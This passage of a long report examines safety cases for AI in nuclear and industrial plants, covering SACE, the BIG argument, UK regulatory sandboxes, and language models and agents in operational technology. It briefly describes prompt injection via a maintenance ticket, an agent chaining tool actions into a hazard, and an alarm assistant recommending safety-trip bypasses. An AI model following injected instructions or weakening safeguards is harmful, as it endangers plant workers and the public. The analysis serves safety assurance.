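Stopping is not always the safest response either, because an arm that stops halfway through a cut may leave a radioactive sample exposed until somebody can deal with it. SACE allows reduced operation instead. If the close-up camera failed, for example, the robot might slowly finish moving the object it was holding and then not pick up another.

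Handing control to a person can also work, but Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who took over from an automated car needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily. People are poor at monitoring a machine for long periods. The few trained glovebox operators would also lose practice, as the valve operators at Yokkaichi might.

### Adding ethics above the system argument

SACE concerns whether the robot is safe enough, and leaves open whether the people who benefit from it are the ones who bear the risk. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, place an ethical argument above the system argument to deal with this. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument has four layers:

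| Layer | What the case has to show |
|---|---|
| Ethics | People share the benefits, remaining risks and limits on human autonomy fairly |
| System | The system is safe inside and outside its operating context, as in SACE |
| Model built for one purpose | The model meets the safety requirements passed down to it, as in AMLAS |
| General-purpose model, where the system uses one | The model lacks dangerous capabilities, or something controls them |

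At the top of the safety case, the developer has to show that no group bears risk without benefit, that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, and that the remaining trade-offs are justified. The glovebox robot might spare its operators most of their radiation exposure but require technicians to open the box to free a jammed arm. Total exposure could then fall while the technicians' share rises, and a safety case based only on the total would not show this. Under the BIG argument, the site would have to justify the technicians' share or change the design, perhaps so that another robot could free the arm.

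The ethical layer also affects safety more directly. Habli and colleagues point out that staff who do not feel able to disagree with an AI cannot oversee it effectively. So if a safety case relies on an operator to stop the robot, it should include evidence about the workplace as well as the stop button.

Studying how people actually work can also improve the system layer. In one example from intensive care, the written procedure requires a nurse to have a prescription before giving a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug and then write the prescription afterward. An AI system that enforced the written procedure would block this. The glovebox team could make a similar mistake if it described the operating context from procedures without also watching skilled operators.

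A system for treating sepsis shows how the layers connect. The system had learned to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure, and sudden changes in the dose can harm patients. The researchers compared its recommendations with what clinicians had done in the same cases:

| Who or what chose the dose | Share of choices with a large change in dose |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 3% |
| Original model | 35% |
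| Model retrained with a penalty for large changes | 8% |

A hazard the researchers had identified at the level of patient care thus led to a specific change in training. But the layers above do not determine whether 8% is acceptable. That rate is more than twice the clinicians' rate, although some of the model's large changes might have been better for the patient.

Trade-offs at the top of the safety case are even less precise. The BIG argument doesn't specify how much radiation a technician may receive for the sake of faster decommissioning, and people could reasonably disagree about what is fair. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements. They describe one that converts social, legal and ethical norms into rules and uses software to find conflicts between them, but people still have to decide which rule takes priority.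 Their examples come from separate projects, and they call for case studies of complete systems.

### Hollow cases and the search for confirmation

Habli and colleagues warn that writing a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. This can happen even when the case covers the whole system. They cite Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The Nimrod had a safety case, but preparing it had become a matter of producing documents.

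SACE could lead to the same result if applied carelessly. Its templates connect every claim to a named document. For example, the claim that the operating context is complete relies on a validation report. A team can write a superficial report and still fill every box in the diagram. Mulvana and colleagues found that the method requires validation at each stage but does not explain how to do it, which makes a superficial report harder to spot.

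Confirmation bias can lead even a conscientious team to look mainly for evidence that supports what it already believes. This is a particular danger in a safety case because the team sets out to show that a system is safe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the published criticisms of safety cases, together with poor guidance and weak treatment of uncertainty. Habli and colleagues also cite Leveson among critics who say that safety cases lack robust evidence as a form of regulation.

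Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. They write about safety frameworks for the most advanced AI models, but draw on their experience with conventional critical systems. They report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check software against its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves, as with the 737 MAX.

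This record supports the top-down approach, because it starts with the hazards, where aircraft makers have made their worst mistakes. It also means that the approach depends most on the work that experts find hardest.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing doubts into the case. They call such a doubt a defeater. It can challenge any claim or piece of evidence, and the authors must either refute it with an argument of its own or accept it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so that later reviewers can see how the team answered them. For the glovebox, some defeaters might be:

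- Dust from cutting settles on the close-up camera, and the vision system then underestimates the size of objects.
- The two arms obstruct each other, although each one follows its own requirements.
- The four tasks that the team analysed are not representative of the ones they left out.

Tests with a dirty lens could refute the first doubt or show that the 20-millimetre margin is too small. The second doubt is a real gap, because SACE covers a single autonomous system and the glovebox team left the interaction of two autonomous arms for later. The team responded to the third by arguing that many of the omitted tasks also involve travelling and grasping. That argument is reasonable for movement but does little to address hazards that arise only in cleaning or packaging.

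Bloomfield and Rushby would also judge evidence by how much it favours a claim over the opposite claim. Take the peer review of the hazardous scenarios. If p is the prior probability that the list is complete and q is the chance that reviewers miss every gap in an incomplete list, then after a review that finds nothing,

P(complete) = p / (p + (1 − p)·q)

This assumes that reviewers never report a gap where none exists. Suppose p is 50%. If the reviewers share the designers' assumptions and would miss the gaps 60% of the time, a clean review raises the probability to only 63%. If outsiders would miss them 20% of the time, it rises to 83%. A site could estimate q by removing known scenarios from a copy of the list and seeing whether reviewers noticed. The estimate would probably be too favourable, because a scenario the team has already thought of is likely to be easier to find than one nobody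 has thought of.

Independent challenge can therefore add more than another round of internal review. The glovebox team suggests having a panel of customers and regulators do the validation at each stage. Regulators on the panel might later have to judge work they had helped check, so the site would need to keep the two roles separate. Bloomfield and Rushby also favour counter-cases, in which someone builds the strongest available argument that the system is unsafe.

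The paper considers a safety case finished only when its writers cannot conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. This is a very high standard, but it still depends on what those people can imagine. Recording a doubt as a defeater makes it harder to ignore, but someone has to think of the doubt first. The paper offers no comparison showing that teams who use defeaters find more hazards.

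Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers often draw the boundary of a system too narrowly. The glovebox's designers treat it as a whole system, but it is one piece of equipment within a larger site. Mulvana and colleagues report that existing guidance on nuclear safety cases concentrates on sites and facilities and offers little for smaller systems like theirs. A fire or ventilation failure in the building could affect several gloveboxes at once, so the site's safety case would have to include the completed glovebox case as one component.

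### Effort, reuse and rework

Adding an AI safety case roughly doubled the time the glovebox team expected to spend on safety assurance. They think experience will reduce this, and they found much of the work falls in the first three stages. But they made the estimate before doing any verification, and the total time could be considerably higher if a few requirements need tens of thousands of tests each.

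The process is easier to reuse than the results. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) shows that it can move between industries by adapting the principles of SACE to railway systems that are still at the concept stage. A second glovebox site could use the same templates and many of the same questions, but it would have to check every answer against its own samples, lighting and staff. If its longest sample extended 500 millimetres instead of 300, the braking distance that doesn't rely on vision would grow from 370 to 570 millimetres, and the arm might no longer have room to work.

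Reuse within one glovebox is more promising. The team expects the tasks it left out to need comparatively little effort, because it will already know how to analyse them and many of them involve travelling or grasping. It also recommends that organisations describe their operating conditions systematically even if they have no plans for autonomy, because doing so led the team to consider failures that had not come up in earlier discussions.

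Design changes can undo some of this work. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a bought-in part that cannot meet its requirement. Engineers may then have to add another component and divide the requirements again, while recording how each one relates to the original hazard. In the glovebox, a slower controller that took 0.4 seconds to react would add 50 millimetres to the braking distance.

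The timing of the safety work is a harder problem. Mulvana and colleagues conclude that a team cannot apply SACE once it has chosen the hardware or built the system. Yet their own glovebox already existed, and they say that very few autonomous systems in the nuclear industry would be designed from scratch. They suggest using information about existing hardware in the early stages to reduce the number of scenarios. Their project shows that engineers can analyse the hazards of existing equipment, but they will have fewer ways to remove those hazards. The team also warns that the safety work may rule out a design entirely. An operator who buys the robot first may have spent most of the money before finding this out.

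## The UK nuclear regulators' trials of AI in safety cases

British nuclear regulators have tried to help operators find such problems earlier by discussing proposed AI systems with them before anyone applies for permission. They ran one of these exercises, which they call regulatory sandboxes, in 2023 and another that ended in March 2026.

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves operators to choose how to meet them. As its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) explains, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the case may have to cover the plant's whole lifetime, every kind of operation and related plants nearby. This framework allows learned components, but few have entered service in nuclear plants, so inspectors have little established practice to compare a proposal with.

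### The 2023 pilot

ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes two applications. A panel of experts from industry and universities chose them by scoring examples. In the first, AI would use plant data to support claims about structural integrity, for example that a vessel will last for its planned life. This is difficult because nobody can predict with certainty where defects will appear or how they will grow, and the failure of some structures would be very serious. In the second, AI would control robot arms in a glovebox in real time, much like the robot that Mulvana and colleagues analysed.

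Adelard, a consultancy that specialises in safety cases, drafted a mock case to start the discussion. Its main claims were:

- Claim: the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound.
  - Sub-claim: it meets its requirements when it enters service.
  - Sub-claim: it will go on meeting them.
  - Side-claim: a system that meets these requirements is acceptable, because they sufficiently define what safety, security and environmental protection demand.

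The top claim covers the whole system, but Adelard built the argument around the AI. The company first identified properties of the AI component that could affect the system's performance, then argued that each effect was controlled.

At the first workshop, participants listed the evidence they would want for the glovebox. They asked whether the robot had a safe state and whether engineers could check it with known inputs and expected outputs. They also wanted to compare the greatest force the arms could exert with the force the box could withstand. If the box is always stronger, the arms cannot push through the wall whatever the AI decides, so that part of the case needs no evidence about the AI. A sharp tool or a dropped sample would need separate arguments.

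Participants did not know how to list the ways an AI could fail, which they expected to be more varied than those of conventional equipment. They worried that an AI would meet its performance objective in a way nobody intended. Some wanted to claim only a modest starting performance and argue that the AI would improve with use. They also suggested introducing the robot in phases, with the AI first learning from an operator, then working under supervision, and finally acting alone within limits set by conventional equipment.

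The ONR/Environment Agency report concludes that operators should compare AI with traditional alternatives, introduce it gradually and repeat the hazard analysis for each intended use. Reliability was difficult to demonstrate, so the safety case would need another basis for judging performance, such as whether the system meets its functional requirements. An operator who moves an AI to a new task should assume that the existing training data are no longer adequate. The regulators preferred general principles to detailed rules because the two applications raised different concerns.

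### Welds and waste in the 2026 sandbox

The second sandbox took seven months, from the announcement of its government funding in September 2025 to the end of March 2026. The Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator joined ONR and the Environment Agency, and four operators brought applications they were already considering. For each application, the participants held a two-hour online session, a half-day online workshop and a full day of in-person discussion.

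All the models were to learn from labelled examples, analyse images and stay fixed after training. ONR groups the work into two use cases, weld inspection and waste, but the waste case contains two separate tasks.

| Task | Operators | What the AI would do | Target | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company (Hinkley Point C) | Find defects in radiographs and decide which ones need action | Detect 90% of defects that need action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews some of the films |
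| Sludge handling | Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services | Estimate from video of falling drops how runny the sludge is, and advise how far to fill a storage container | Judge at least two drops in every three correctly | Qualified staff decide how far to fill it |
| Waste sorting | Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services | Pick out particular items from mixed waste | Put no waste in the wrong category; the model now detects about 80% of the items | A conventional gamma detector checks the items that the AI picks out |

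The weld target is modest enough to test directly. At 95% confidence, 29 successes out of 29 would support the claim, as would 45 out of 46. Even 29 examples of each type of defect may be hard to find, because nuclear manufacturers produce few bad welds. ONR advises developers to decide at the start whether they can use artificial images or images from other applications. Developers would then have to show in the safety case that those images resemble the real welds closely enough.

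A 90% detection rate leaves much of the safety argument to other parts of the plant. Suppose 100 of 10,000 welds have a defect that needs action. An AI that just met the target would clear about ten of the defective welds. ONR describes the radiographer's job in two ways, but in both the radiographer sees only a sample of the films the AI has cleared. If that sample is 5%, the radiographer will on average see fewer than one of the ten. Sampling could reveal that the AI's performance has declined, but it gives little protection against a leak from any particular weld. The plant would have to rely on later checks, such as a pressure test, or on equipment that limits the consequences of a leak.

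The developers trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so the tests could not directly measure how often the AI would flag a sound weld. If it flagged 10% of the 9,900 sound welds in the example, it would produce 990 false alarms. ONR treats this as a trade-off for the operator to settle in the specification, because a more cautious setting misses fewer defects but causes more rework.

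The sludge target depends on how errors occur. If the AI judges each drop correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance that it judges at least two out of three correctly is

3q² − 2q³

which is about 90% when q is 0.8. But three drops of the same sludge, filmed by the same camera, could easily all mislead it in the same way. The developers had not yet built the training set. They would probably drop materials of known properties on a test rig, so the case would also have to show that real sludge behaves like those materials.

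For waste sorting, the existing manual process puts no items in the wrong category, because careful inspection comes before a gamma check. The AI would replace the inspection. Whether an 80% detection rate is acceptable depends on where missed items go. If operators treat all waste as intermediate-level until the AI picks out an item and the detector confirms that it is low-level, a miss only wastes expensive storage space. If they treat all waste as low-level by default, a missed intermediate-level item goes to the wrong place, and a detector that checks only the AI's selections won't catch the error.

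The industry estimates that these proposals would save about £20 million on weld inspection for a typical new power station, £100 million to £500 million on sludge handling, and more than £400 million on waste sorting across the nuclear decommissioning estate.

### What the participants concluded

ONR's technical findings start from the AI's role in the plant. The operator should consider how people will supervise the AI, what the system must do, and whether another layer of defence backs it up. In some of the applications, machine learning played only a small part in the overall operation and other steps partly compensated for its failures, so the safety case could rely less on the AI.

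The participants thought established risk assessment methods still worked. Applying them requires comparing the AI with the alternatives over the system's whole lifetime, but operators often lack the real-world data to do this. Incomplete requirements also make failures harder to identify.

ONR found it easier to validate a model that does one task, which it calls narrow machine learning, than a general-purpose one. For example, a radiographer can look at a marked film and judge whether the defect is there. This advantage applies only when a person checks the film, but the weld proposal would save money by having radiographers check fewer films. They might also lose the skill to judge them. ONR wants the safety case to consider that loss, especially where a person makes the final decision or must take over when the AI is unavailable.

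After deployment, planned upgrades and gradual shifts in the incoming data can invalidate the original evidence. ONR does not think every change requires complete revalidation. It recommends a procedure for judging whether a change affects the inputs, the data quality, the model's behaviour or any safety function that depends on it.

Operators remain legally accountable for the plant even if they buy the AI from suppliers who want to keep their data and methods secret. ONR expects operators to have enough expertise to assess what they buy, but says this expertise is currently scarce in the nuclear sector. Contracts should provide for evidence of performance and traceable updates. Otherwise, a supplier could improve its model for other customers and leave the nuclear operator with test results for a version the plant no longer uses.

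ONR also suggests using early operation to decide how strict the controls should be. A waste site could begin with extensive checks, measure how often the AI makes each kind of error, and then remove the checks that prove unnecessary. The equipment would need to be flexible enough to allow these changes, so the operator has to plan for them from the start.

The main conclusion was that nothing fundamental made the proposals incompatible with existing regulation. This finding is limited. The participants discussed proposals and fragments of mock safety cases, and nobody deployed a system. One stated aim of the project was to speed up the use of AI, and the industrial partners had little time to comment on the report. ONR says its findings are not a formal regulatory position and a separate, independent team would assess any real application. A proposal that did well in the sandbox could still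 fail that assessment, in which the applicant would have to supply the evidence.

### AI-modulated systems

ONR also commissioned research on what operators could justify using AI for. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) proposes that assessors begin with the "AI-modulated system", which includes the AI and everything that shapes or depends on its behaviour, such as the training data, the designers, the operators, the monitoring equipment and the connected plant. Adelard avoided the more common term "AI-enabled" because it implies a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

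For weld inspection, this system would include the radiographer, the rule for sampling cleared films, and the welder, whose methods determine which defects occur. A new welding technique could change the images and make the model less reliable, even if the software stayed the same. An assessor who examined only the trained model might not learn of the new technique.

Adelard describes three claims that an operator could make about a hazard:

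- The plant can tolerate any failure of the AI.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but people or other equipment will prevent it.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but it prevents or reduces greater risks, and the remaining risk is ALARP.

The claim of tolerance is the simplest to support, for example by limiting a valve to a range in which every setting is safe. But Adelard points out that a random number generator would be equally safe within that range. The operator must still show that the AI does something useful, or the safety case contains no reason to prefer it to conventional equipment.

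Preventing an error requires something that can recognise it. Conventional equipment usually cannot work out the correct answer to a task that needs AI, or the operator would use it instead. It can only check whether the output lies within safe limits. Adelard also advises against basing reliability calculations on a model's own confidence values. Kläs and colleagues partly avoid this objection by giving credit only for the share of failures that the component flagged in tests, though that share may change when the inputs change.

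The claim about greater risks is useful where people currently do dangerous work. A robot with a high failure rate might be justifiable if it spares workers a large radiation dose and they can recover from its failures safely. If somebody has to enter the contaminated area to free it after each failure, the argument may not hold.

### How much assurance a use needs

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) sorts uses by how much independence the AI has and what happens if it fails. Systems that only inform or advise rate as low risk, those with limited control as medium, and fully autonomous ones as high. Another table combines the consequence of a failure with the chance of noticing it:

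| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors or people can readily detect the failure | Low | Low | Medium |
| They can hardly detect it, or not at all | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are relative, and Adelard warns that an advisory system can still pose a high risk if it misleads operators about a critical decision. For example, the AI in the 2023 structural-integrity proposal would control nothing, so it would rate low on the scale of independence. But if the safety case relied on its prediction that a vessel had no dangerous crack, the other table would rate it high, because a wrong prediction could have a significant effect and remain hidden for years.

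How easily a system can recover from a failure also matters. Adelard accepts that some AI with a minor safety role will be hard to monitor, but thinks operators may be able to tolerate its failures if the system can fall back to a safe state. A sorting machine can stop and leave an item on the table, but an overfilled container of sludge may be difficult to empty.

The tables leave out how often failures occur, because Adelard considers this too hard to estimate for many AI systems. An AI that fails once a day can therefore have the same rating as one that fails once a decade. The tables can help a regulator decide how closely to examine a proposal, but they cannot show that its risk is tolerable.

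Adelard recommends starting with uses that pose minimal safety risk, such as maintenance predictions, then moving to safety-related uses where conventional equipment can keep the AI within limits. An example of the second stage could be an AI that shuts down a process early, with a conventional trip as backup. AI that is harder to monitor would come later. Safety-critical AI would come last, under tight constraints, and only where the operator could show that the benefits outweighed the added risk.

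Adelard's main finding is that AI components cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software, except in the simplest applications. British nuclear practice is to justify conventional software by showing that its developers followed good practice at every stage and by having independent experts examine the result. Neither method works well for AI, because good practice is still changing and the experts can do little except test the trained model from outside. The studies reach this conclusion by analysing how AI works, without testing a component. The finding does not rule out modest claims, such as the 90% detection rate for welds.

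According to ONR's summary of the research, nobody has yet found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. However, operators can use AI successfully in many applications alongside conventional technology. ONR now sees signs that a suitable architecture could make an adequate safety case possible for some of these applications. Nuclear power stations already rely on their shutdown systems in much the same way.

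Adelard is stricter than ONR about changes after deployment. It expects any change to the training process to require complete revalidation, because even reordering the training data can produce a noticeably different model. ONR's selective approach is easier to defend for changes outside the model, such as a new display.

### What changed between 2021 and 2026

Adelard had already examined British nuclear regulation for ONR in *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which Robin Bloomfield co-wrote. According to ONR, the study found that the regulator's general safety principles were strong but that its detailed guidance would need interpretation before being applied to AI. The study also set out the first version of the route map.

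The updated Adelard route map keeps the same four areas of work: the regulatory framework, the skills of regulators and industry, system architecture and data, and technical standards. It allows one to two years for the first phase, which identifies the gaps. Five years after the original route map, Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is still at an early stage of that phase. The 2026 research is more specific about where in a plant an operator could justify AI, but it still lists most of the methods for assuring the AI itself as future research.

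In September 2024, ONR and its Canadian and American counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sets out high-level principles on engineering practice, human factors, system architecture, lifecycle management and the assurance case. It also includes a diagram that sorts uses into four boxes according to how independently the AI acts and how serious its failure would be. ONR used this diagram to explain that the 2026 sandbox aimed to help the industry move gradually from the box with little independence and minor consequences towards the middle of the diagram. Adelard's tables add a third factor, which is whether anyone would notice a failure.

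The three regulators also warned that people may second-guess an AI or trust it so completely that they stop checking. They suggested conventional software safeguards and better training to reduce the risk. These would matter for weld inspection, where a radiographer who has seen the AI correctly clear hundreds of films may look less carefully at the next one.

These documents broadly agree but are not independent of each other. Adelard wrote the 2021 study, drafted the mock cases for the 2023 pilot and carried out the 2026 research, and ONR commissioned or helped write all of them. Bloomfield was also involved, so the documents' agreement with Bloomfield and Rushby adds little independent support.

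### From the plant's argument to the component's evidence

In effect, the regulators combine top-down and bottom-up arguments. They start with the harm the plant could cause and the protection it already has. These determine what the AI may do and how much the safety case relies on it, which in turn determines the evidence the component needs. Test results can then change the plant's design. If the waste-sorting model never improves beyond 80%, the operator could send every item past the gamma detector instead of only those the AI selects.

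The sandbox shows this method more clearly for the AI's role than for its performance targets. The 90% detection rate for weld defects is the current industry standard, and the sludge target is preliminary. ONR's report does not derive either figure from a tolerable rate of leaks or overfilled containers. The mock case used in 2026 covers whether the requirements are sufficiently defined and whether the system meets them now and in the future. For welds, the plant's safety case would still have to justify missing one serious defect in ten.

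It also takes judgement to decide whether an effect on safety is minor or significant, whether two layers are independent enough, and which changes require new tests. For now, ONR expects the evidence to be defined separately for each application, in proportion to the AI's role and the risk it adds. This lets operators propose new methods, but two inspectors could reasonably ask for different amounts of evidence for the same component.

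ONR planned to follow the sandbox with a public event in the second quarter of 2026, briefings for industry and other regulators by the end of September, and a handbook for future sandboxes by the end of the year. It intends to review progress on the weld and waste applications with its partners in early 2027.

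## Language models and AI agents in operational technology

The models in ONR's 2026 sandbox each did one task and stayed fixed after training. A large language model (LLM) can reply to almost any text, so the same model can summarise a shift log and suggest why a pump has stopped. An AI agent is software, often built around an LLM, that can also take actions by itself.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers both language models and AI agents. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies ask operators to understand AI, to consider whether and how to use it in operational technology, to set up governance and assurance, and to build in oversight and failsafe practices.

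### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies' clearest statement about language models is in the reliability row of a table of risks. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, producing plausible but false information. They conclude that LLMs and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. By safety they mean functional safety, which concerns physical harm to people and property.

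This is strong advice but not a ban, and the agencies leave open what counts as a safety decision. A language model that shuts a steam valve at high pressure clearly makes one. If the model instead flags the pressure reading to an operator as probably false, and the operator leaves the valve open, the operator has formally made the decision. The agencies' reasoning applies to this case too, because one of the dangers they list is false information reaching decision-makers.

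They also say that plants typically use predictive models at the network levels from field devices to site-wide supervision, and language models in the business network, on data exported from the plant. An LLM assistant in the control room would be closer to the process than these language models are.

### What confines the component and what needs a wider judgement

Some of the recommendations put a boundary around the AI. Others can be followed only by someone who knows the whole operation.

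| Recommendation from the agencies | Type | What a safety case would need |
|---|---|---|
| Push data out of the OT network, using one-way transfer where it goes to business networks | Confinement | Proof that nothing can travel back |
| Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop | Confinement | A list of everything the AI can change, and proof that the human has time to step in |
| Return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails or performs badly | Confinement | Tests of the switch, and staff who can still run the plant |
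| Compare AI with established technology before choosing it | Judgement | The risks and benefits of each option at this plant |
| Treat people as ultimately responsible for functional safety | Judgement | Named people with enough authority, time and knowledge |
| Involve senior leaders, define roles and audit the system | Judgement | Evidence that somebody acts on what the audits find |
| Add the AI's failures to existing safety and incident procedures | Judgement | A hazard analysis that covers the AI and everything that relies on it |

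The measures that confine the AI component suit a bottom-up argument because an engineer can test each one at the component's boundary. The remaining recommendations need a top-down argument, at least in outline, because judging whether AI is worth its added complexity requires knowing how the plant could harm people.

The agencies' worked example shows how easily a team can skip that step. A fictional operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. The only stated risk is that somebody might replace equipment too early. A failure that the AI does not predict could matter far more if the generator supplies emergency power to cooling pumps. An engineer who started from the loss of cooling would have found this risk. The agencies' list of key people for AI governance includes company leaders, technical experts and cybersecurity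 teams, but not functional safety engineers as a separate group.

### Why a language model is hard to bound

The steam controller on column C-1 sends one number to one valve. If the valve moves in steps of 0.1%, there are 1,001 possible commands, and a few lines of conventional logic can check any of them against the pressure. A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 200-token replies is

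50,000²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴⁰

Nearly all the strings of text a language model could produce are nonsense, but no simple rule identifies the dangerous ones. For example, whether "the transmitter is probably faulty" is helpful or dangerous depends on whether it is true. A designer can reduce the problem by making the model choose from a list of approved responses. Conventional software can then check that the chosen response is on the list, but not that it is the right one.

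The inputs are just as open-ended. A guard can reject a temperature reading outside the sensor's range, but an assistant may read shift notes, manuals and typed questions, which have no such range. The agencies list prompt injection among the risks specific to AI. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in text the model will read, such as a maintenance ticket, and the model follows it.

Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so identical questions can produce different answers. One correct answer in a test is therefore weak evidence. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question once in 200 attempts, testers would need to ask it about 600 times for a 95% chance of seeing that answer. Developers can reduce or remove the randomness, but a small change in the question's wording may still change the answer.

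Giving an agent tools widens the range of effects it can have. An agent with ten tools, such as those for searching records, sending messages and creating work orders, can use them in 100,000 different sequences in a five-step task, before counting variations in what it writes in each message or order. Steps that are harmless alone may be harmful together. For example, an agent could find a record of repeated false trips, create a work order to inspect the pressure transmitter, and schedule the work for a day when the backup is also out of service.

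Koelemij distinguishes an AI's capability (what it can work out) from its authority (what it can influence in the plant), and argues that risk comes from combining the two. This suggests limiting the agent's tools, because engineers can list and test its permissions much more easily than its reasoning. The limits must also cover indirect authority, because an agent that can only write work orders still has authority over a valve if technicians carry out its orders without question.

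Suppliers can also change the model, so an operator who rents one from a cloud service may be using a different version from the one tested. CISA advises operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain their AI features, and to ask whether a product can run on site without a constant internet connection. Vendors should also warn customers when they discover that the AI can give improper advice. With these terms, an operator would know when to repeat the tests, but repeating them for a general-purpose model is a large job because it has so many uses.

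A supplier can also withdraw the model. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) asks what would happen to a plant if a fall in the AI market made an application unavailable overnight, and recommends keeping the ability to run without it. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial systems, but any operator should be able to answer his question.

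### An assistant that recommends alarm responses

An LLM assistant in the control room of column C-1 could receive copies of alarms and measurements over a one-way link and show operators the likely cause and a recommended response on a separate screen. It would have no connection to any valve, so it would meet the strictest of the agencies' recommendations on data flow.

Suppose the steam valve sticks slightly too far open. The pressure rises slowly over 20 minutes and sets off an alarm. The operator should close a second valve by hand. But the site's records contain many similar alarms, most of them caused by a drifting transmitter, so the assistant suggests checking the transmitter first. The operator sends a technician to do that, and the pressure reaches the trip setting before anyone closes the second valve.

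The table estimates how such advice changes the operators' performance. All the figures are illustrative and assume that operators respond wrongly in 4% of cases when the advice is right and 70% when it is wrong.

| | Average over all alarms | Steam valve stuck open |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives wrong advice | 2% | 30% |
| Operators respond wrongly without the assistant | 10% | 10% |
| Operators respond wrongly with the assistant | 5% | 24% |

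On average, the assistant halves wrong responses, but for the stuck valve it more than doubles them. If the valve stuck once a year, demands on the trip from this cause would rise from 0.1 to 0.24 a year. With a trip that fails once in 1,000 demands, events that get past it would rise from one in 10,000 years to one in about 4,200 years. The assistant stops reducing wrong responses when about 9% of its advice is wrong, so an assessor would need to know the error rate for each dangerous upset, not just the average.

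Operators may learn from experience to trust the assistant when it misses a dangerous upset. Suppose 20 alarms in 1,000 come from a dangerous upset, and the assistant recognises 19 of them but also wrongly labels 49 of the other 980 as dangerous. More than two-thirds of its warnings would be false, but its reassurances would be right 931 times out of 932, so operators would have little reason to doubt the one that was wrong. CISA advises operators to compare false positives with how often true positives occur, and warns that people who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it.

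The assistant can also weaken the trip. If it calls an activation spurious and recommends a temporary bypass, staff may take that as a technical justification. Four extra eight-hour bypasses a year would leave the trip out of service for 32 hours, or about 0.37% of the time, and raise its probability of failure on demand from 0.001 to nearly 0.005. Staff at the site AIChE described bypassed safeguards without advice from AI, and an assistant trained on records from such a site might recommend bypasses too.

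ISO/IEC TR 5469 would probably put the assistant at level C, outside the safety function but able to affect it. The operator could then reduce the risk in several ways:

- The assistant shows the approved procedure for the alarm first, and adds its own suggestions below.
- It gives no advice on alarms that leave too little time to check it. In the simulated cooling-water failure on C-1, reading a paragraph and checking it could have used up much of the operators' two minutes.
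- It never recommends a bypass.
- Operators learn to compare its advice with a second source. CISA suggests alternative sensors and people's own senses.

The first measure raises the question of whether the site needs a language model. A fixed list of alarms and responses contains no made-up answers, and CISA asks operators to consider established technology before more complex AI. The assistant would have to prove useful for unusual combinations of alarms that the list does not cover, which also have the fewest test cases.

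Testing has to include the operators, because the result depends on more than the model's accuracy. The site could run simulated upsets with and without the assistant, and sometimes deliberately make it give wrong advice. A claim that operators respond correctly to a stuck valve at least 90% of the time would need the same evidence as the weld target, such as 29 successes out of 29. That many trials is manageable for one upset, but the site would need a separate set of trials for each upset that matters, and new sets after a supplier changed the model.

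### Separation between control and safety layers

Most of these arguments rely on the trip staying independent of the control room and its computers. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) lists it under its other name, Trisis, among malware built for industrial targets. The attack shows that a plant drawing alone is not enough evidence that the control and safety layers are separate.

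Reliability figures for a trip describe random faults. An attacker who can reprogram the trip can make it fail at a chosen moment, and can arrange the demand for the same moment, which is an extreme form of common-cause failure. The safety case therefore needs a claim that nobody can change the safety controller without authorisation, supported by evidence such as:

- a list of every computer and account that can write to the controller
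- tests showing that the controller rejects changes during normal operation
- regular comparisons between the running program and the approved copy
- attempts by an independent team to reach the controller from the AI's server and its supplier's remote connection

Engineers must be able to program the controller, so some route to it has to exist. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* points out that an attacker who takes over an engineering workstation gains a path that the plant created for legitimate maintenance. A language model's output can reach the controller by the same path without an attacker. If an engineer asks the model to draft a change to the trip logic and loads the result after a hasty review, the model has influenced the safety layer even though no network link connects them.

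The information shown to operators needs protection too. Eurasia Review's article describes a US advisory from April 2026 on Iranian-affiliated attackers who interfered with controllers' project files and altered what operators saw on their displays. The attacks disrupted operations and caused financial losses, though the advisory did not document a catastrophic physical failure. An alarm assistant that reads the same false data as the display would repeat the error, and the operator might take this as confirmation. The alternative sensor that CISA recommends helps only if its signal arrives by another route.

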